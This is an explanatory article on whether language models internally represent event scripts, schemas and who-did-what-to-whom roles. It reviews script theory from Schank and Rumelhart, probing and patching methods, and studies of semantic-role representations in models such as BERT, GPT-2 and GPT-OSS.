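# Do Language Models Internally Represent Event Scripts and Schemas?

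## Event scripts, and what would show that a model has them

An event script is stored knowledge of how a familiar kind of event goes: who takes part, what objects they use, what steps they take and in what order, and what has changed by the end. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how people understand stories that leave out most of the action. Language models can now easily write such stories and answer questions about them. It is harder to tell whether they do this using something like a script in their internal activity, or only produce text that fits one.

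### Schemas and scripts

A schema is any general knowledge structure with slots that particular cases fill. A schema for a room has slots for its ceiling, furniture and size. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett built a theory of memory on schemas in 1932. Brewer and Nakamura (1984) recount in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* that Bartlett defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences", and thought of schemas as unconscious, generic structures that people abstract from many particular cases.

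American psychologists paid little attention to schemas until 1975, when the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several others revived the idea in a more explicit form. Minsky's version, the frame, has slots that accept only certain kinds of filler. If nothing in the situation fills a slot, people fill it with a default. For example, they assume that a room has a ceiling without looking up. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Andrew Ortony then proposed that each slot has a distribution of likely values, and that filling one slot changes the defaults of the others.

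A script is a schema for a sequence of events. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the notion together with a program, SAM, that used scripts to understand text. The standard example is a visit to a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted a full version from a later book by the same two researchers:

| Part of the script | Restaurant visit |
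|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes, in order | Entering, ordering, eating, exiting |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

Each scene breaks down into smaller steps. Ordering, for example, runs from the customer picking up the menu to the cook preparing the food. The steps form a causal chain, in which each action makes the next possible. Schank stressed in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that the chain can branch. Customers may order from a waiter or take what they like from a cafeteria counter, and they may pay a cashier or put the meal on a bill. The branches meet again at the points that define the event, which for a restaurant are eating and paying.

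Readers of the story "Anna sat down, ordered soup and left a tip" infer that Anna ate the soup, and probably also that someone brought it to her and that she paid for it, though the story states none of this. On the script account, the story calls up the restaurant script, Anna fills the customer slot, soup fills the food slot, and the script's defaults supply the missing steps. Schank pointed to a grammatical sign of the same process. A writer can go on to mention "the waitress" without introducing one first, because the script already includes one. People largely agree on the steps of such scripts, so the defaults are not peculiar to each reader.

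### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through layers, often several dozen. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and other components transform the result. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. From the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a story, it selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

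Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that govern these computations, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in a very large body of text. The training objective does not refer specifically to events or restaurants. If a model has a restaurant script, its general knowledge of restaurant visits must be stored in the weights, and its application of that knowledge to Anna's visit must appear in the hidden states as it processes her story.

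Researchers are unlikely to find a script stored as a labelled record, though. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, made this point about much smaller networks in the 1980s: "There is no representational object which is a schema." A network stores connection strengths, and a schema is a pattern of activity that those connections tend to produce in response to suitable input. Researchers therefore have to look in a language model for activity that works as slots, defaults and ordered steps would. This makes the search harder, because almost any regularity in the activity could count as a loose sort of schema.

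### Reading hidden states and changing them

The usual tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to recover some property from them while the model itself stays unchanged. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a customer has eaten. They collect many short stories, label each one "eaten" or "not eaten", and run them through the model, recording the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each story. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

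$$p(\text{eaten}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

matches the labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on stories that it did not see in training, the property is decodable at that layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes how researchers repeat this layer by layer to find where a property is easiest to recover, and then use the result as a shortlist for further experiments.

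A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to scripts. One common check is to shuffle the labels among the training stories and retrain the probe. Accuracy on new stories should then drop to chance, and if it does not, something in the experimental design is leaking the answer. Another check is a control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these labels are unrelated to meaning, a probe that learns them well is powerful enough to memorise words, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the model represents scripts.

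The most important check for scripts is the text-only baseline, a predictor that receives the same text but not the model's hidden states. If counting the words in Anna's story predicts "eaten" as well as the probe does, the hidden states have added nothing. Word counts are an easy baseline to beat. A modern text-embedding system, which turns a whole passage into one list of numbers, is hard to beat, but it is itself a trained neural network and may contain event knowledge. A tie with an embedding baseline therefore does not show that the property can be predicted from surface features of the text, such as which words appear.

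Probes only read. To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the internal activity and watching the output. There are three main ways to do it:

- Removal deletes part of the activity. Researchers can switch off an attention head, or erase one direction from a hidden state. With $v$ as a direction of length one, the new state is $h - (h \cdot v)v$.
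- Activation patching uses two texts that differ in one respect, say one in which Anna eats the soup and one in which she sends it back. Researchers copy a hidden state from the first run into the second and measure how much the probability of some continuation, such as "she was full", goes up.
- Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model writes, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

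All of these methods can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that patching can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that steering can damage fluency or accuracy. A random change of equal size is a sensible minimum comparison, since a large enough change in any direction will affect what a model writes.

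### Three grades of evidence

These methods give evidence of three strengths. The weakest is behavioural, such as a model answering yes when asked whether Anna ate the soup. Stronger evidence is that a probe can decode "Anna has eaten" from the model's hidden states. The strongest is that the model uses this information, so that changing it changes what the model goes on to write.

Behaviour is weak evidence that a model has event scripts, because researchers have been printing the restaurant script in papers and textbooks for half a century, and a model can learn to recite it from those.

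Showing that a model uses information takes much more than showing that the information can be decoded from its activity. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of what is present in model activity, but drawing conclusions from presence alone still requires care. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap using a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The study broke these hidden states down into many narrower features, some of which mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answers. Removing this shared group flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large group that mattered only to the probe and 1% for a random group. The rankings of features for the probe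 and the model overlapped by only about 12%, so the model did not rely on most of what the probe used.

Failure to decode a script does not prove that the model lacks one, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count easily from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. The study did not involve events, but nothing about scripts suggests that they would behave differently.

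In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied probes, text-only baselines and steering to the same stories. Four models wrote 2,000 stories, and at the end of each event a probe predicted whether the coming events would bring a change within a character, between characters or in the surrounding world. The probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead, but beat both main text-only baselines for the next event only. Steering towards or away from social events worked at high strengths in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The same protocol gave no comparable control in Google's Gemma, where the probes had scored highest. This shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what an intervention will do, though it does not prove that Gemma makes no use of the information, since steering at another layer or strength might have worked.

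### The word-association explanation

Words from the same script tend to occur together. Texts that contain "sat down", "soup" and "tip" also tend to contain "ate", "waiter" and "bill". A system that has learned only which words occur together will therefore rank "ate" highly after Anna's story, without representing Anna, the soup or the eating. Anyone who claims that language models have event knowledge has to address this possibility.

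Association can do a surprising amount. Rumelhart and his co-authors built a network with 40 units, one for each of 40 descriptors of rooms, such as "oven", "sofa" and "very small". They asked two people to imagine five types of room and to judge which descriptors applied, which gave 80 room descriptions. They then set the connection between each pair of units from co-occurrence alone:

$$w_{ij} = \ln \frac{p(\text{both present})\; p(\text{both absent})}{p(\text{only } i \text{ present})\; p(\text{only } j \text{ present})}$$

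In the network Rumelhart and colleagues built, two descriptors that usually appear together get a positive connection, and two that exclude each other get a negative one. When they fixed "oven" and "ceiling" as present and let the network settle, it filled in a kitchen with a stove, sink, refrigerator, toaster and cupboard, and set the size to small. Fixing "bed" and "sofa" together produced a large bedroom with a fireplace, so the default size depended on which other descriptors were present. The network's 40 units allow $2^{40}$ combinations, but from single starting descriptors it settled into just five, one for each type of room.

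So a system built only from pairwise co-occurrence can have slots, defaults, and defaults that depend on one another. A model's ability to fill in a missing step therefore cannot by itself show that it has a script rather than word associations, and a representation learned from co-occurrence can still be a schema. The disagreement is over what structure the learning produces, and the room network lacks two things that a script needs. Its connections are symmetric (the weight from "oven" to "sink" equals the weight from "sink" to "oven"), so a network of this kind for restaurants could not record that ordering comes before eating. It would also have no way to mark who ate and who served.

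Association also covers more than how often words appear next to each other. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains how methods from the late 1980s onwards place words close together in a numerical space when they contribute to passages in similar ways, even if they never appear side by side. "Soup" and "bisque" can be close in this space, for example. The classic word-vector methods ignore word order, treating a passage as a bag of words. Modern language models process order and context, so they could represent more than association, but this isn't evidence that they do.

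Work on prediction gives the explanation some support. *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference* (Pichotta and Mooney, 2016) compared networks that worked on explicit event structures, each a verb with its participants, with networks that worked on raw text. The raw-text networks were about as good at predicting missing events, so a system can predict events well without having event structures built in. Prediction scores alone, however, cannot show whether the raw-text networks formed event structures of their own.

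However, people seldom write down what everyone can infer, a tendency that Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, discuss as reporting bias. The steps most central to a script may be the ones that ordinary stories mention least, which leaves less text from which a model could learn them by association. This may not matter much for today's models, because their training text includes how-to guides and recipes that spell out the obvious steps.

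Schank had already seen that a keyword is not enough to call up a script. The sentence "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant" contains the word "restaurant", but a reader does not wonder what the oil company ordered. Such a sentence should not activate the restaurant script, even though the word "restaurant" will still evoke menus and waiters by association.

### Five tests of a script representation

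*A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory* (Thorndyke and Yekovich, 1979) argues that schema theory places so few constraints on its own processes that it can explain many results after the fact. Claims about scripts in language models will have the same weakness unless researchers decide in advance what would count as evidence against them. Five tests follow from the parts of a script, and on each test a model that has scripts should produce different results from one that relies only on word association.

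**Roles separate from fillers.** A filler is the person or thing that occupies a role in one event, as Anna might occupy the role of customer. "Anna handed Ben the menu" and "Ben handed Anna the menu" contain the same words, but in a restaurant the first suggests that Anna is the waiter and the second that Ben is. A model with a script should represent the customer in a way that carries over from Anna to anyone else. To check this, researchers can train a probe to identify the customer with one set of names and test it on another. They also need to vary whether the customer is the grammatical subject, because otherwise the probe may only be finding subjects.

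**Defaults for unstated steps.** After the story about Anna, the hidden states should encode that she has eaten. Word association could also produce this result, so the more informative half of the test is whether the model drops that default when the story contradicts it. If Anna sends the soup back untouched but still leaves a tip, the story contains the same food words associated with eating, but the hidden states should encode neither that she has eaten nor that her hunger is gone.

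A model that has a restaurant script should represent the order of its events. Stories with their sentences shuffled are a natural comparison because they keep every word but lose the sequence. The harder cases are stories that narrate events out of order, such as one that opens with the tip and then goes back to the soup. A probe must then recover the order in which events happened, even though the order in which they are mentioned is easier to read. The model should also allow for the branches in Schank's chain. For example, people pay before they eat at many fast-food counters.

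**The same structure across wordings and stories.** A probe that learns to detect "the customer has ordered" from stories about diners and soup should still work on stories about a sushi bar, with different dishes and verbs. This test also needs a strong text-only baseline, because word vectors place related words close together and a probe could pass by relying on that similarity. A stricter test compares different scripts. Schank described a sub-script for complaining that scripts for different services could share. If a model organises events this way, its internal pattern for a complaint about soup should resemble its pattern for a complaint about a hotel room.

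**Interventions with the right consequences.** Suppose researchers find the part of a model's internal activity that records whether Anna has eaten, and switch it from yes to no. If that record belongs to a script, the effects should follow the script's causal chain. In the continuation, Anna should still be hungry, her bowl should still be full, and a question from the waiter would make sense. Her name, her table and the fact that she ordered soup should stay the same. Swapping the internal markers for customer and waiter should reverse who pays whom. Word association alone would suggest only a drift in topic towards or away from food. This is the most demanding of the five tests and the only one that directly tests whether the model uses the record. A model could pass the other four just by behaving as expected or by having activity from which the information can be decoded. A model can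 easily pass this test by accident if researchers measure only the change they hoped for, so they need to measure what should have stayed the same just as carefully.

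## How models represent who did what to whom

To apply the restaurant script to a story, a model has to distinguish the customer from the waiter, regardless of their names or which one a sentence mentions first. Researchers have mostly studied a smaller version of this problem, which is identifying who did an action, and to whom, within a single sentence.

### Roles and grammatical positions

The agent of an event is the participant who does the action, and the patient is the participant who undergoes it. These participant roles, which linguists also call semantic or thematic roles, belong to the event. Subject and object belong to the sentence, and passive sentences pull the two apart:

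| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | tiger | panther |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | panther | tiger |

The first two sentences describe the same event, and the last two describe its reverse. A system that always treated the first noun as the agent would get both passives wrong, while one that registered only which words occur could not distinguish the two active sentences. To get all four right, a system must combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

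Readers rarely need grammar to work out who did what to whom in ordinary text. Anyone who knows that boys kick balls can find the agent of "the ball was kicked by the boy" from the meanings of the words. Careful studies therefore use reversible events, in which either participant could plausibly have acted, so that the agent can't be identified by how typical each participant is for the role.

Some older models handled such events badly. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. Surprisal rose less when two participants swapped roles than when a new participant replaced one of them, and in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the swap made no difference. Only a replacement brings a new word into the sentence, so the models were probably responding more to particular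 words than to who did what.

Models still have difficulty with unfamiliar verbs. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested people and models on a made-up verb, "blorked", among nouns that made its meaning hard to guess. People did about equally well on active and passive test sentences, while the models were reliably less accurate on the passives. These results are behavioural, so they don't show what the models' hidden states contain.

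### Similarity between whole sentences

The most direct comparison of roles and grammar inside models starts from 94 active sentences about reversible events, such as "The lawyer saved the author". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote four variants of each:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
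| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The key comparison is between two variants of "The lawyer saved the author". "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but reverses who saved whom. Both variants reuse the original nouns and verb, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain the result.

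Denning and colleagues ran the sentences through four models: BERT and GPT-2 Small, with a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. BERT processes each word in the light of the words on both sides of it, and the other three use only the words that came before. To represent a whole sentence, the researchers took the hidden state of BERT's special summary token, or of the full stop in the other models. They rescaled each number in the state by its usual mean and spread, so that a few very active units could not dominate, and then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of sentences:

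$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1 \rVert \, \lVert h_2 \rVert}$$

In all four models, the sentence with the same grammar but the opposite meaning was closer to the original than the sentence with the same meaning but different grammar. The result held across layers, and averaging over all tokens gave similar results. Size did not seem to help, since the two larger models showed the same pattern.

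People showed the reverse pattern. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), and hid the critical pairs among unrelated ones. On average, participants rated "The author was saved by the lawyer" as at least as similar to the original as the near-synonym "The attorney rescued the writer". They rated "The author saved the lawyer" as no more similar to the original than the variant that changed the words, grammar and roles.

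The comparison with people is loose, because people give a considered answer to a question about similarity, while researchers compute the cosine from states the model uses to predict text. The model's answer to the same question might be a fairer counterpart to the human ratings, but Denning and colleagues chose not to prompt the models because a prompt also tests whether a model understands the instructions.

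### A small signal in a large state

Cosine similarity adds up agreement over every number in the hidden state, so a feature affects it only as much as its size allows. As a toy example, suppose a state has three parts. The first is 5 for the shared vocabulary, the second is +3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one, and the third is +1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is. The original sentence is then $(5, 3, 1)$, its passive is $(5, -3, 1)$, and the active sentence with reversed roles is $(5, 3, -1)$. The similarities to the original are

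$$\text{passive, same roles: } \frac{25 - 9 + 1}{35} \approx 0.49 \qquad \text{active, reversed roles: } \frac{25 + 9 - 1}{35} \approx 0.94$$

The sentence with the opposite meaning has a state almost identical to the original's, as measured by similarity. A probe that read only the third number would still identify the agent correctly every time, and the model's later layers could do the same. The first experiment therefore shows that roles account for little of the overall state, but the model may still have a fully usable record of them.

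Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for such a record, using 1,200 sentences about giving. They put 50 sets of words into 12 constructions, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction had two versions, with the giver and receiver swapped. With this many constructions, no simple rule, such as checking for the word "by", could determine whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver.

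The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two hidden states, whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the remaining two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Accuracy was often above the chance level of 0.5 but mostly below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged around 0.63, but its scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out. A signal like the third number in the toy example would have given much more consistent accuracy across new constructions.

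The failure could have causes other than a lack of role information. A model might mark the agent in the state for the noun, such as "man", rather than at the full stop. It might store roles in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The classifier also had to judge whether two sentences matched, which is a less direct test than naming the agent of one.

The attention heads gave a much clearer result. For every head in BERT, Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on ten attention weights per sentence. These weights set how much information passes between the participants, the object and the verb. The best of the 144 heads reached 0.79 on unseen constructions, and its accuracy hardly changed as the two sentences became grammatically less alike. In this head, the verb and the word for the transferred object both attended more to the agent than to the patient. This pattern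 held in most constructions, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence.

Denning and colleagues report this figure alongside a human score of 0.703. The human score is the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar, so the comparison does not mean that BERT identifies agents better than people do. They tested attention heads only in BERT because the method needs attention in both directions.

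They also did not switch the head off, so its pattern is decodable but might play no part in BERT's predictions. Claims about role heads need the control that Timkey and Linzen (2026) use in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* for a similar claim about heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They make the same intervention on other heads and compare the effects on the predicted next word.

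### Roles in models trained from scratch

Commercial models learn from so much text that it is hard to tell where any ability came from. So in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small GPT-style models of their own, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their layers, to predict the next token in about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia.

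They then tested the models on questions about roles in ordinary sentences. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", one question is "Who took a walk?", and the system has to mark where the answer starts and ends. The score, F1, combines how much of the marked text is correct with how much of the correct answer it covers, on a scale from 0 to 100. There were three conditions:

| Parameters in the layers | Random layers | Frozen pre-trained layers | Full fine-tuning |
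|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

In the random condition, the layers kept their arbitrary initial weights. In the frozen condition, they kept the weights they had learned from Wikipedia, and a linear readout learned to find the answers. In full fine-tuning, every weight could change. At the largest size, pre-training appears to add 18.6 points and full fine-tuning on the questions another 21.1.

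The 18.6 points overstate what the frozen layers contain. In both the random and the frozen conditions, Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word when it enters the first layer. They did this because the input used a special token to separate the question from the sentence, and the models had not been trained on that use of the token. The embeddings could therefore adapt to the task, and pre-trained layers may make better use of adapted embeddings than random layers do.

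In a stricter check, Griffiths and Musolesi froze every embedding except the separator's. The advantage over random layers fell to 3.6 points at the largest size (31.6 against 28.0) and 2.7 at the next largest, both statistically significant. The two smallest models showed no reliable advantage, which they attribute to the limited effect a single trainable token can have in a network of two or four layers. They also probed individual layers before any training on roles and got scores of 10 to 26, but they used only 500 examples, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

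So word prediction alone teaches small models something about roles, but much less than the headline gap suggests. The questions are also easier to answer by shortcut than those of Denning and colleagues. A system can answer "When did someone take a walk?" by spotting a date, and in most ordinary events the participants could not plausibly swap roles. But the training text was tiny by current standards, and the largest model was still improving when its training ended, so these figures are weak evidence about the limits of larger models.

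#### Removing role neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for single neurons that specialise in a role. They found the main patterns of variation in neuron activity, kept the patterns that separated the roles, and picked the neurons that contributed most to each, up to 20 per layer. They then set those neurons' weights to zero in the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on the questions, and measured the change in F1 on questions about that role:

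| Neurons removed | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Removing time neurons reduced performance at every model size. Removing agent neurons reduced performance in the two smaller models but improved it in the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or conflicting representations of the agent, so deleting some of them removes interference.

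The evidence for the reversal is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest model's rise to 24.0 on agent questions after the removal started from a very low score of 9.6. Replications on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, used five runs each and a different procedure, in which the researchers removed the neurons after training the readout and did not retrain. Removing agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 and by 0.8 in the larger. In Pythia, the effect went from −8.3 at 70 million parameters to +0.5 at 410 million, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. Removing random neurons did almost nothing. The replications support the finding that the effect shrinks as models get larger, but not that it reverses.

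The fading may mean that larger models spread information about agents over more neurons. It may also be partly a product of the method, because 20 neurons make up about 4% of a feed-forward layer in the smallest home-made model and less than 1% in the largest. An analysis of whole components is inconclusive. The number of components that account for 80% of the effect on agent questions rose from 2.3 in the smallest model to 21.3 in the larger GPT-2, but their share of all components fell from 58% to 44%.

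Other roles do seem to depend on fairly small sets of components. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compared prompts that call for different roles, such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". The first calls for a destination like "office", and the second for an instrument like "truck". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 20 components accounted for 89 to 92% of the estimated influence on the answer, and the components were largely different for different roles. A Llama model of similar size shared about half of its most important components with Pythia but only 14% of the connections between them.

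Aljaafari and colleagues studied roles such as beneficiary, instrument, location and time, but not agent and patient, so their results do not extend to who did what to whom. Each prompt also contains a preposition that indicates the role, and a model could learn from association alone that tools follow "with the". Rewording the prompts for two of the roles changed the results little, which somewhat eases this concern.

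### Binding fillers to roles

To represent who did what to whom, a model has to record which participant has which role, for example that the chef is the agent and the painter is the patient. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Finding a neuron that responds to agents would not explain how a model solves it. If the hidden state were only the sum of the vectors for chef, painter, agent and patient, it would be the same when the painter was the agent and the chef was the patient.

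Paul Smolensky, who had helped to build the room network described earlier, proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It gives each filler a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, multiplies each filler by its role, and adds up the products:

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. For example, let chef = (1, 2), painter = (3, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). "The chef pushed the painter" becomes

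$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "The painter pushed the chef" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

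The two matrices differ, although the fillers add up to (4, 3) in both cases. The roles depend on the event and not on how the sentence is worded, so "The painter was pushed by the chef" would get the first matrix again.

To recover a filler, one multiplies the matrix by an unbinding vector $u_j$ that gives 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role. Here the unbinding vector for the agent is simply (1, 0):

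$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \text{chef}$$

Applying the same vector to the second matrix returns (3, 1), the painter. This also works when the roles share a column. If the patient role were (1, 1), overlapping with the agent role, the first sentence's matrix would become $\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$, and the agent's unbinding vector, (1, −1), would still return the chef. Exact recovery only requires that no role vector be a weighted sum of the others.

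Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real hidden states have this form. They filled the template "the (subject) will (verb) the (object)" with 77 occupations and five verbs. For each model, they learned filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation to make the formula match the model's representation of each sentence as closely as possible. For language models, that representation was the hidden state at the full stop.

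They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between sentences that the formula accounts for. It was above 0.90 for three text-embedding models and above 0.60 for three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). The fit may be weaker for language models because their training doesn't require the full stop to summarise the sentence.

Zhang and McCoy used the formula to calculate the weights of probes for the subject, verb and object, and these probes did about as well as ordinary trained ones. They also tested whether the structure affects what a model writes. A prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should lead to "actor". Copying in the right hidden state from a prompt about a linguist changed the answer to "linguist", and so did adding a difference calculated from the formula. Across layers and positions, the effects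 of these two interventions had correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

But the template limits what this result can show about roles. In "the actor will see the student", the actor is the subject, the first noun and the one doing the seeing, while the student is the object, the second noun and the one seen. The template never separates these properties, so Zhang and McCoy's "subject role" could stand for being the subject, coming first or doing the seeing. The patching prompts are slightly more informative, because the model has to take the subject of an active sentence and supply it after "by" in a passive one.

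### Roles in larger and newer models

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses, in seven language models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers first trained a small network to reproduce each sentence from the language model's hidden state at the full stop. It was always right for simple sentences, and usually reproduced more than half of the complex ones word for word.

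They then replaced the real state with one calculated from the formula, using different kinds of role, and checked whether the small network could still recover the sentence from it. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked well, while roles based on its grammatical function worked much less well. At the full stop, these models therefore seem to store mainly word order.

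This is a good explanation for the first results of Denning and colleagues, who also took their sentence representations from the full stop in three of their four models. If the state records word order, a passive sentence will look very different from its active counterpart, while swapping the participants will change only two positions. The state still contains enough to work out who did what, because the order of the words, including "was" and "by", determines the roles, but the model may not have combined the words to represent those roles.

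Models use sentence structure when a task requires it. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to turn active sentences into passive ones, which it did correctly 94% of the time. They then replaced the hidden states for every input word, at every layer, with states calculated from the formula. When the formula used roles such as "adjective modifying the object", the model's accuracy on this and five other tasks in language, logic, arithmetic and code stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

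McCoy and colleagues also made targeted changes to GPT-OSS's representation of a sentence. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" from the object and added it to the subject, and the model continued as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended 90% of the time on average. Edits succeeded when they followed the structure of the sentence but mostly failed when they followed only word order.

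Editing a word's state was usually enough to change which word filled its role. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well without also editing the states of other words. GPT-OSS therefore appears to spread structural information across the sentence, which is another reason a probe at a single token might miss it.

McCoy and colleagues also came close to testing whether roles are separate from fillers. They fitted the formula to sentences in which certain words never appeared in certain roles, for example "scientist" never as a subject, and then used it to predict the hidden states for the missing combinations. If a model stored "scientist as subject" as a single item, the formula could not have learned that item from the fitted sentences. With $n$ unfamiliar combinations in a sentence, guessing where the leftover words belong would be right at most $1/n!$ of the time, or one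 time in six for three words. The predictions were right substantially more often, so the models must build at least some of these combinations from reusable parts.

Even here, the parts are grammatical. The sentences that GPT-OSS turned into passives all began as active ones, so their subjects and agents coincided. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) separates them by crossing role with position, and scores each sentence by the log-odds of the answer "doctor" over "lawyer", where a positive score names the doctor as the agent:

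| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | agent | first | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | agent | second | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | patient | first | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | patient | second | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in all four cases. On average, making the doctor the agent raises the score by about 10.3, and putting the doctor first raises it by about 0.9. The scores for the patient are much closer to zero, perhaps because doctors are more likely than other people to treat someone, regardless of the sentence. The study compares scores in pairs, which removes this kind of constant preference. Because this is a single worked example, it is more useful as an illustration of the right design than as evidence of how models generally behave.

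### Whether the results conflict

Denning and colleagues found little role information in hidden states, Griffiths and Musolesi found some, and Zhang and McCoy found states that a formula with roles largely reproduces. Most of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each of them measured:

| Study | What it measured | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues | Similarity and matching of whole sentences | Roles that outweigh grammar, or that a linear classifier can match across 12 constructions |
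| Griffiths and Musolesi | Answers read from the states of individual words | Pre-trained layers that beat random ones on ordinary text |
| Zhang and McCoy | Fit of a formula in one active template | States that combine words with positions |

A model could easily produce all three results if it stored words by position at the full stop, kept some information about roles at the words themselves, and had heads that link verbs to their agents when a prediction depends on that link. The toy example shows why such a model would fail the similarity test.

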